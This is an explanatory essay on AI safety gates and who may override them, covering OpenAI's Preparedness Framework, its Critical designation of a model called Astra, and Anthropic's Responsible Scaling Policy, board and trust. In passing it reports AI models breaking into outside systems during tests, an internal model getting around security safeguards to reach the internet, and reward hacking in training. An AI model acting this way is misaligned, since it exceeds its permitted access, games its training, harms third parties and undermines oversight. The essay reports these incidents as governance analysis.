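# Who should be able to override safety gates on AI training and deployment

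## What a deployment gate is and how one is overridden

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. A gate is a test that a model must pass, or a condition it must meet, before the developer trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. An override is any decision to set aside a gate's requirement. People disagree about whether the power to override should belong to the company's executives, its board, the engineers who run the models, a government regulator, two people acting together, or nobody.

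Developers publish their gates in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they test for severe risks and what they must do in response to the results. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a gate requires stronger safeguards or a stop. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An OpenAI model reached Critical for the first time in the summer of 2026.

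### Astra, August to September 2026

On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

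OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company in this situation to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI took a narrower step. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet a set of stricter security controls and let the rest continue. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

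There is a decent case that the narrower pause complied with the Framework. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that Astra had reached Critical, and the Framework calls for additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level. OpenAI could also argue that the stricter controls served as the missing standard for Critical models, so work that met them could continue. The problem with this second argument is that the published Framework specifies security controls only for High models. OpenAI also wrote in the Framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so.

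In its post, OpenAI credits the decision to internal evaluations and expert assessments, and otherwise identifies who made it only as "we". Outsiders could not be sure which staff did the assessing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

OpenAI disclosed more on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

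The two-week pause does not prove that gates work, because the gate may not have caused it. Another unreleased OpenAI model had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the pause came after that break-in and was meant to harden its training infrastructure. But Fortune noted that the company told reporters its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. The public record does not show whether the gate or the break-in caused the pause, or who ordered it. The Framework does not set a length for pauses.

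OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August after setting new safety and security requirements for it, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It did not disclose who approved the restart.

OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. The Framework now unambiguously required safeguards sufficient for both development and release, and in the post announcing the designation, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained the designation to reporters, but this does not show who made the decision.

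Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained it to resist misuse better. In OpenAI's tests, which tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions by the model, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

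For the release, at least, there is some record of who decided. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the OpenAI staff group that reviews test results, and a determination by "OpenAI leadership" that the safeguards were sufficient. The Framework defines leadership as the CEO or someone the CEO designates. The public therefore knows which office was responsible and can guess who decided, but can't tell from the card's statement whether anyone on the SAG objected or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee looked at the decision before launch.

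On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, the link in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still led to the April 2025 update. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said a framework to codify this was still in progress. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, usefully explains the company's current practice at each stage from training to release, but does not revise its decision rights. As far as outsiders can tell, the April 2025 version still applies, and OpenAI is selling a model above its top threshold,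 although the company had expected to update the Framework before doing so.

### From test to decision

The Framework's process starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous capability. To approximate what a determined attacker could extract, testers use the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The results go into a Capabilities Report, which is sent to the SAG. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study.

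The Framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the threshold is not decisive on its own. Astra's biology results show why someone has to make that judgment. OpenAI ran four tests for High capability. Because its models often refuse biological questions, it also calculated what each score would be if every refusal counted as a success.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
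|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed two of the four thresholds on the unadjusted scores and three on the adjusted scores. The Framework has no rule for how many are enough. OpenAI used the adjusted scores and, as a precaution, treated the model as High, though it noted that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative. The thresholds also rest on judgment. OpenAI said they were difficult to set for three new tests of Critical biological capability, and it chose provisional figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

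The cyber decision left even more room for judgment. OpenAI's experts watched Astra build a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, but found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections. They asked for an attack on the official release, which took Astra another 12 hours. Astra also broke a hardened operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the firm's main test suite. The Critical threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems. Someone could have used these facts to argue that Astra was below Critical, and OpenAI deserves credit for ruling that it was not.

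Once a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk. The SAG also considers what other companies have already released, which bears on the marginal-risk argument that releasing a risky model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose it. The Framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements on roughly that ground, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that the company publicly admits doing so, and that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's.

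The SAG can then recommend deployment, further testing or stronger safeguards. Leadership decides whether to deploy, and the board can reverse that decision. The standard throughout is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the safeguards sections give no required level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism seems right, because whether a model passes the gate depends mostly on how someone interprets "sufficiently".

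In frontier safety frameworks today, software usually does much of the testing, but people make the decisions. An automated gate instead blocks or pauses work by default, without waiting for a person to decide. OpenAI added something close to this for Astra. Its system card describes new "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether the model behaves as its developers intend. An Astra model must pass them before OpenAI's own staff can use it widely as a coding agent. A failure keeps the model from being used this way until something changes, whereas a high score on a biology test sends a report to a committee. After the model passes, a period of restricted use comes before wider access. However, the card's section on internal deployment gives no pass mark and does not identify anyone who may excuse a failure.

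By November, OpenAI had at least one gate that can stop work without a meeting. Training now takes place offline, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

### Four kinds of override

Overrides come in four kinds, and a company can forbid one while leaving the others wide open.

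- A waiver is permission to go ahead in one case despite a failed gate. If OpenAI's CEO had launched Astra after the SAG judged its safeguards inadequate, that would have been a waiver.
- A stop halts work that has passed its gate, and stop authority is the power to order one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a real one, in which the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured.
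- A reinterpretation is a ruling that the model did not cross the threshold, or that the gate does not cover this case. Had OpenAI decided to ignore refusals on the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's 90% would have become 63%, safely under the line.
- An amendment changes the gate's own rules. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, made one in February 2026 when it rolled back a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of models it could not control, as Axios reported.

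The waiver, which is what most people picture, is probably the least worrying of the permissive kinds, because somebody has to admit that the gate failed and take responsibility for going ahead. A reinterpretation leaves much less of a trace, since on paper the gate held. OpenAI's partial pause on 7 August may count as a reinterpretation, if one reads "halt further development" as meaning all development.

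A ban on waivers does little good if the same people can still reinterpret and amend the rules. Under the Preparedness Framework, they largely can. The SAG, whose members are appointed by leadership, settles doubts about whether the Framework covers a given model. Leadership also decides on proposed changes to the rules after a SAG recommendation, as it does with other decisions under the Framework.

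A bypass means getting past a gate without an authorised override. For instance, a team might describe a new model as a minor update so that nobody tests it.

### Releasing and stopping

"Override power" includes both the power to release a model that has failed a gate and the power to stop one that has passed. These powers serve different purposes, and there are good reasons to give them to different people, although debates often treat them as a single power held by one person.

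A wrong stop wastes time and money, but the company can usually undo it, whereas a wrong release may be irreversible. The Framework only tracks dangers whose harm is immediate or beyond remedy once it occurs. If ten people can each stop a training run, and each has a 5% chance of doing so by mistake, the chance that at least one of them halts the run wrongly is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming their mistakes are independent. If the same ten people could each release a model, with the same error rate, the chance of a bad release would also be about 40%. A company might well tolerate the unnecessary halts but should not tolerate the bad releases, which suggests letting many people stop a run but few approve a release.

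The two powers also require different knowledge. Whoever watches a run will often see trouble first and may have only minutes to act, while a release decision can wait for reports and outside advice. OpenAI already divides the work this way. It expects teams alerted by its monitoring system to pause suspicious activity themselves, but only leadership can approve a launch.

This argument has limits because stops have drawbacks. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The August pause seems to have affected safety research too, since the company put safety and alignment workloads first in the queue for the new environments. Someone also has to be able to lift a stop. But if an executive can restart a run an hour after an engineer halts it, the engineer has only delayed it by an hour. Restarting a run is a use of the power to release,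 so it matters that nobody outside OpenAI knows who cleared the run on 28 August.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement about who should hold these powers comes down to three questions of fact.

Who should be able to override a gate depends partly on whether the people with that power give in to pressure. If executives facing a launch date, or engineers facing their managers, tend to let models through, that is a reason to give the power to outsiders. It is also a reason for precommitment, which means binding oneself now so that one cannot, or will not, choose differently under pressure later. If executives and engineers mostly resist the pressure, the case for taking the power away from the people who know the model best is much weaker.

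A gate can err by blocking a safe model, which is a false alarm, or by passing a dangerous one, which is a miss. Having nobody who can grant a waiver does more harm when false alarms are frequent, and having nobody who can order a stop is more dangerous when misses are. Passing the long-running model that OpenAI had to withdraw from internal use was a miss. OpenAI also warned Astra's users to expect some false alarms, saying that its monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

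Whether a gate should have no override depends partly on whether people bypass or rewrite strict gates. Having no override looks safest if the tests are good and people would give in to pressure to waive the gate. But the company still employs the people who label the models and write the rules. If they would respond to a gate they can't override by going around it or amending it, an open waiver with a name attached might be safer.

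## The case for letting executives decide

OpenAI leaves the final decision on a gate to one executive, and Anthropic leaves it to two. There is a good case for this arrangement, but it supports giving executives the power to stop a model much more strongly than the power to release one.

### Who decides now

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the CEO or a delegate "all final decisions", including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises, and its position is weak. Leadership appoints its chair and members, and decides each year whether to reappoint the members. The chair makes any final decision for the group, so a majority of members can't necessarily overrule the chair. The Framework also calls for the SAG's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

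The SAG can't delay a launch by withholding its advice, either. Leadership may decide without it, and the Framework specifically denies the group any power to "filibuster". But OpenAI documents its decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) gives the decision to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, staff experts draft a Risk Report on the dangers of Anthropic's models and the company's reasons for going ahead with them. After colleagues comment, the CEO and RSO make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. They then inform the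 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of outside trustees. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument, the board and the LTBT must also approve the report.

The RSO approves development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, monitors whether safety work has enough resources, receives reports of violations and decides what the policy means. An RSO who wanted to let a model through might never need a waiver, because a favourable reading of the policy could have the same effect. But "CEO and RSO" most naturally means that both must agree, which would give the RSO a veto that OpenAI's SAG lacks. The procedure does not specify what happens if they disagree, and the RSO is on the CEO's staff.

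The two companies also differ on amendments. Anthropic's rule in the table below comes from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | SAG | Staff experts who draft the Risk Report |
| Who decides | CEO or a delegate | CEO and RSO |
| Who else can intervene | The board can reverse the decision | The board and LTBT must approve if the marginal-risk argument plays a major role |
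| Who settles doubts about the rules | SAG, on whether the Framework covers a model | RSO |
| Who changes the rules | Leadership, after a SAG recommendation | The board, on a proposal from the CEO and RSO and after consulting the LTBT |

Anthropic's executives also have more discretion. OpenAI's leadership is supposed to ask whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, whereas Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks, a judgment with no fixed threshold. In February Anthropic separated what it planned to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommended for the whole industry but would not promise to follow alone. It did commit to delaying its most capable models if it had a clear lead over everyone else, but warned that it would often lack the information to know whether it did. Anthropic's executives therefore often have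 little to override, because the requirement is largely their own judgment.

One defence of openly letting executives decide is that it is at least honest. In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, prefers candour about a company's constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react. This defence seems reasonable, though limited. If the CEO is going to decide anyway, a policy that says so lets outsiders direct their questions to the right person.

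### Why executives might decide well

Executives can see more of the relevant evidence than anyone else. They receive the test results and the safety staff's advice, and they know about unreleased models, the company's security and its contracts. An outside body would have to ask for all of this, and might not know what to ask for.

But this is a better argument against letting outsiders decide than against letting the company's own safety staff decide. The SAG reads the same reports as OpenAI's CEO and presumably understands them better. If knowledge of the model were all that mattered, the SAG should make the decision.

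Executives can commit the staff needed to fix a safety problem. A safety committee can find a model's safeguards inadequate, but it usually can't assign a hundred people to improve them. Only someone with authority over the whole company can put that much product work on hold to do so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy this spring. Its product teams stopped developing most new features, and each reassigned team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work.

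Executives can also respond to dangers that no gate covers. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, Claude models broke into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment and left it connected to the internet. A threshold for dangerous capabilities would not catch a mistake like that. Anthropic paused some of its training in response and didn't cite any threshold in its account of the pause. Anthropic (2026) had already clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the RSP doesn't require it.

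One argument for letting executives decide is that a CEO can act within hours, while a board has to be convened and a regulator briefed. The Preparedness Framework has a fast track for urgent reports, in which the SAG handles the report quickly and its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. Some cases need a faster response than even a CEO can give. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes and pause the work automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time.

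Speed matters much more for stopping work than for releasing a model, but the rule against filibusters covers both. It lets the CEO halt a dangerous run without waiting for a committee, which is sensible, but it also lets the CEO launch a model before the committee has finished. OpenAI could let leadership stop work alone but require a written SAG recommendation before any release. It would probably lose little by doing so, because releases are only occasionally urgent and the SAG could use its fast track for those that are, such as an update that repairs a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale.

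Finally, a single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible. When a committee approves a bad launch, each member can blame the others, whereas OpenAI's rules make it clear in advance that the CEO is answerable. This works less well in practice because the companies rarely disclose who made a particular decision. OpenAI mostly attributed its decisions on Astra to "we", and Anthropic did the same for its pauses this summer.

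### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence in favour of executives is that their companies have repeatedly slowed themselves down this year, at some cost.

Anthropic's summer training pause came after the July incidents and another that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August. For several weeks, the company stopped training its unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. It used the time to build a classifier, a program that monitors for attempts to probe or escape the environment. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review and others needed a better version of the classifier. Anthropic had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests.

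It had intervened in training twice before that. In February it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and put those back only after repairing them.

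OpenAI's pauses followed a similar pattern. On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. The report came a week before OpenAI's finding about Astra, so the company seems to have stopped at least some work because of the break-in, before the Critical threshold became relevant. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

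Unlike these stops, the most impressive one did not come after something had gone wrong. On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model (the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) until at least January. He said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees from model-building teams to safety and security work.

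These episodes are evidence that executives will sometimes slow down. They are weaker evidence about overrides, because each company chose to stop, how long to stop, and what would count as fixed. None of the pauses tested whether a CEO who wants to launch would hold back a model that failed a safety gate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, welcomed the summer's pauses as a first step but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

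The summer pauses may also have set the companies back less than a pause usually would. OpenAI and Anthropic held back training at around the same time, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by stopping alone.

### Revenue, rivals and a stock listing

The main objection to executive control is that the person who decides whether a model is safe is also responsible for the company's revenue, competitive position and share price.

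These responsibilities fell close together at Anthropic this November. The company's *Announcements* page records the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The next day the company began presenting its shares to investors. The shares started trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The training delay followed 11 days later. Under the RSP, the CEO and RSO were responsible for deciding whether to launch the models. These dates don't show that the listing affected either the launch or the delay. But a CEO whose company is about to list has an obvious reason to want a launch to go ahead, and outsiders have to trust that this made no difference.

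Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay. This is some evidence that investors don't always punish caution, but one morning's trading doesn't show much, especially as Nolan also reports rumours that weekend of a major Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. A six-week delay is also a small sacrifice for shareholders compared with cancelling a finished model.

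The conflict of interest exists even if the CEO is neither greedy nor careless. Suppose, with invented figures, that launching early would earn a company an extra $2 billion but carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. If the company can lose at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected loss is $1 billion, so the launch looks profitable. The expected loss to everyone is $5 billion, so the launch is a bad idea unless the public gains more than $3 billion from getting the model early. A CEO who served shareholders faithfully would launch either way. The argument from accountability has the same flaw, because a CEO can lose a job and a fortune but can't pay for the damage from a disaster of that size.

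Executives may care about more than shareholders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The delay fits that description. But his proposals suggest that competition limits how far he will go alone. He suggests that lawmakers require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic itself will try a wait of 14 days.

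Rivals also give executives an argument for going ahead. When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February, it reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but every developer can make the same argument at the same time, and each has a financial interest in believing it. Anthropic partly recognises this in its rules, which require approval from the board and LTBT when marginal risk is important to the case. However, someone must first decide that the argument played a "major role", and the procedure does not specify who.

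The power to appoint advisers makes the conflict worse. A SAG member who advises against a launch may need to be reappointed a few months later by the CEO who wanted it. Even a CEO who doesn't want to punish anyone will tend to choose advisers whose judgment seems sound, and those are often people who usually agree with the CEO.

Executives at both companies still decide for now, but both companies accept that executives shouldn't have the last word on everything. In a June report, OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

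### Whether openness is enough

Defenders of executive control can reply that a conflict of interest is tolerable if the executive has to explain each decision to people who can judge it. Companies now do this in three ways, some much more helpful than others.

The simplest safeguard is to put the reasons in writing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, commits it to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable. The document must include foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. This gives a director or investigator something specific to check later, and it should also prevent some careless decisions. It does much less to restrain an executive who is determined to launch, since someone under that executive will write the justification.

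Publishing the reasons is better because critics outside the company can attack them. Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from August sets out the company's case on misaligned models as numbered claims, lists ways the analysis could be wrong, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. Each report must also discuss whether certain past decisions to use powerful models internally still appear reasonable.

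The weakness of the reports is that they often come out too late to prevent a bad decision, because they aren't published with each new model. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but for a risky model that it uses only internally, it has 30 days after recognising the danger. By then the model may have done a month of work inside the company. The prospect of public embarrassment may still deter executives from some bad decisions.

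Giving staff access to the reasoning is more promising. Employees can recognise a misleading account of a model they helped to build, and they may hear of a decision before the public does. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones with all staff who have regular clearance. Staff can report violations anonymously and take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI offers only a summary on request.

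Executives show some sign of listening to their staff. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter this summer asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses that followed. But Amodei signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, so it is weak evidence of what happens when staff and executives disagree.

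Executives can also help reduce this access. In February, Anthropic's RSP entitled all staff with regular clearance to unredacted reports and required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each draft. By July, the company was promising unredacted reports to at least 200 people, and feedback from colleagues who no longer had to be separate. Tighter secrecy may be justified now that Anthropic's models are more attractive to thieves, but the CEO and RSO propose changes to the policy, including to how many people can check their work. An employee who finds a serious error in the full report can complain about the launch, but the RSP doesn't give them the power to stop it.

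## The case for a board or trust that can overrule executives

A company's board can reverse the CEO's decision or replace the CEO, which worried employees can't do. Directors don't run the business day to day, so they can judge a launch they haven't spent months preparing. They also don't need the CEO to reappoint them, unlike the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial this spring, Musk's expert on nonprofit law said that choosing and evaluating the CEO is a particularly important duty of a board. He added that a board may properly fire a CEO who isn't advancing the organisation's mission, Piedmont Exedra reported.

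An ordinary board would do little to resolve the conflict of interest, though. Directors who put shareholders first would approve the hypothetical $2 billion launch in the previous section for the same reason the CEO would. A second body helps only if its members are required, or at least free, to consider harm to everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to build such a body, in different ways.

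### What OpenAI's committee can halt

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, gave the board the right to reverse leadership's decisions. This power is weak by itself, because directors have to learn of a decision and agree to oppose it, possibly after the model is on sale.

In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members at that point were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman left the committee that year, according to Fortune (2025). According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, "along with the full board",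 can delay a release until the company has dealt with any safety concerns.

The committee's current powers come from a negotiation with two states. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, which the OpenAI nonprofit controls. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The two lists, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), are nearly the same. These are the main terms on safety:

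- The SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is within the risk thresholds for release.
- California's version also promises the SSC a contract with the company that gives it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives everything its directors receive.
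- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

These terms give the SSC broad power to stop releases, but not to release a model that the executives want to hold back. This limit is sensible because a wrong release can be much worse than a wrong stop.

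The mission-only rule is probably the most valuable of the four because it directly addresses the conflict of interest. In the invented example, a director would have to count all $5 billion of expected harm, not just the $1 billion that would fall on the company. California's memorandum applies the same rule to the SSC's decisions. But the rule is written for directors and committee members, while the Preparedness Framework leaves the launch decision to the CEO. Altman is also a director, so the rule covers him when he acts as one, but it is less clear whether it covers him when he approves a launch as CEO.

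It is also unclear how far the SSC's power extends beyond releases. The SSC oversees "model development and deployment", and its approval right could plausibly cover a dangerous training run or the use of a model inside the company. However, the only halt either state mentions is a halt to a release. The contract might settle this, but OpenAI has not published it. The question matters because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test of an unreleased model, when there was no release to halt.

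The SSC answers to the nonprofit's board, whose directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. That board defined the SSC's authority in a written resolution in 2024 and could presumably rewrite it. OpenAI has to warn California before making any material change. Its memorandum with the state doesn't expressly provide a veto, but California can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the state's consent. This makes the SSC's powers considerably harder to amend than the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI's leadership can change on its own.

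### Two delays

The clearest public example of a board holding back a model comes from Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May. He told the court that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, he said, its requests for more information had ended up delaying a model. He also said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony in its September update and calls it encouraging.

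It is encouraging and suggests that the SSC can slow a launch just by asking questions. The SAG has no such power, since the Preparedness Framework forbids it to filibuster. But the public doesn't know which models the SSC delayed, for how long, or whether the executives had been keen to launch them. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays they would accept anyway.

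At the trial, Kolter spoke of requesting delays, the same word he had used to Fortune in 2025, whereas the agreements with the states let the SSC "require" them. Perhaps he was only being polite to colleagues, but an executive can refuse a request, and there is no public example of the SSC ordering a halt against an executive's wishes.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. Its trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors. In the original design, they would elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a trustee who opposes a launch doesn't need the CEO's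 goodwill to stay on.

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, executives need explicit approval of a Risk Report from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) only when the marginal-risk argument plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. GovAI describes this requirement as applying to any decision "partly based" on marginal risk, but the policy is narrower. If executives cite rivals' models only as a supporting reason, they may not need that approval.

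Anthropic has put this check in a sensible place, because "our rivals are doing it anyway" is the argument that executives under competitive pressure are most likely to accept too easily. The check has two weaknesses. Executives can avoid a vote by arguing that a model's risks are low in absolute terms, or that its benefits outweigh them. The vote is also on a periodic Risk Report instead of a particular launch, and the RSP doesn't require the board or the LTBT to approve the analyses of individual models that Anthropic publishes between reports.

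Version 3.2 of the RSP gave the LTBT some useful powers in April 2026. The LTBT can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the reviewers. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult it. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with almost nothing removed. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

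Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the LTBT do, so the trustees could vote before reading the review. Anthropic says it will try to work toward finishing reviews first. In the meantime, trustees with doubts about a marginal-risk case could withhold their approval until the review arrives.

The veto held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The board approves changes to the RSP "in consultation with" the LTBT, so it could abolish the veto even if the trustees objected. The trustees' main protection against this is their power to choose directors.

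### Who controls the trust

This protection is strong on paper, but a single vacancy can weaken it. When the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board, the company announced that directors appointed by its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) now made up a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by 7 October 2026, one of the four seats the trust could fill on the seven-seat board was vacant. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the CEO, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the board had split along those lines over a risky model, Amodei would have cast the deciding vote on his own decision. The LTBT's separate veto would then have been the only outside check.

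Anthropic changed how votes were divided among its shareholders before it listed its shares in November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, describes five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the board, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

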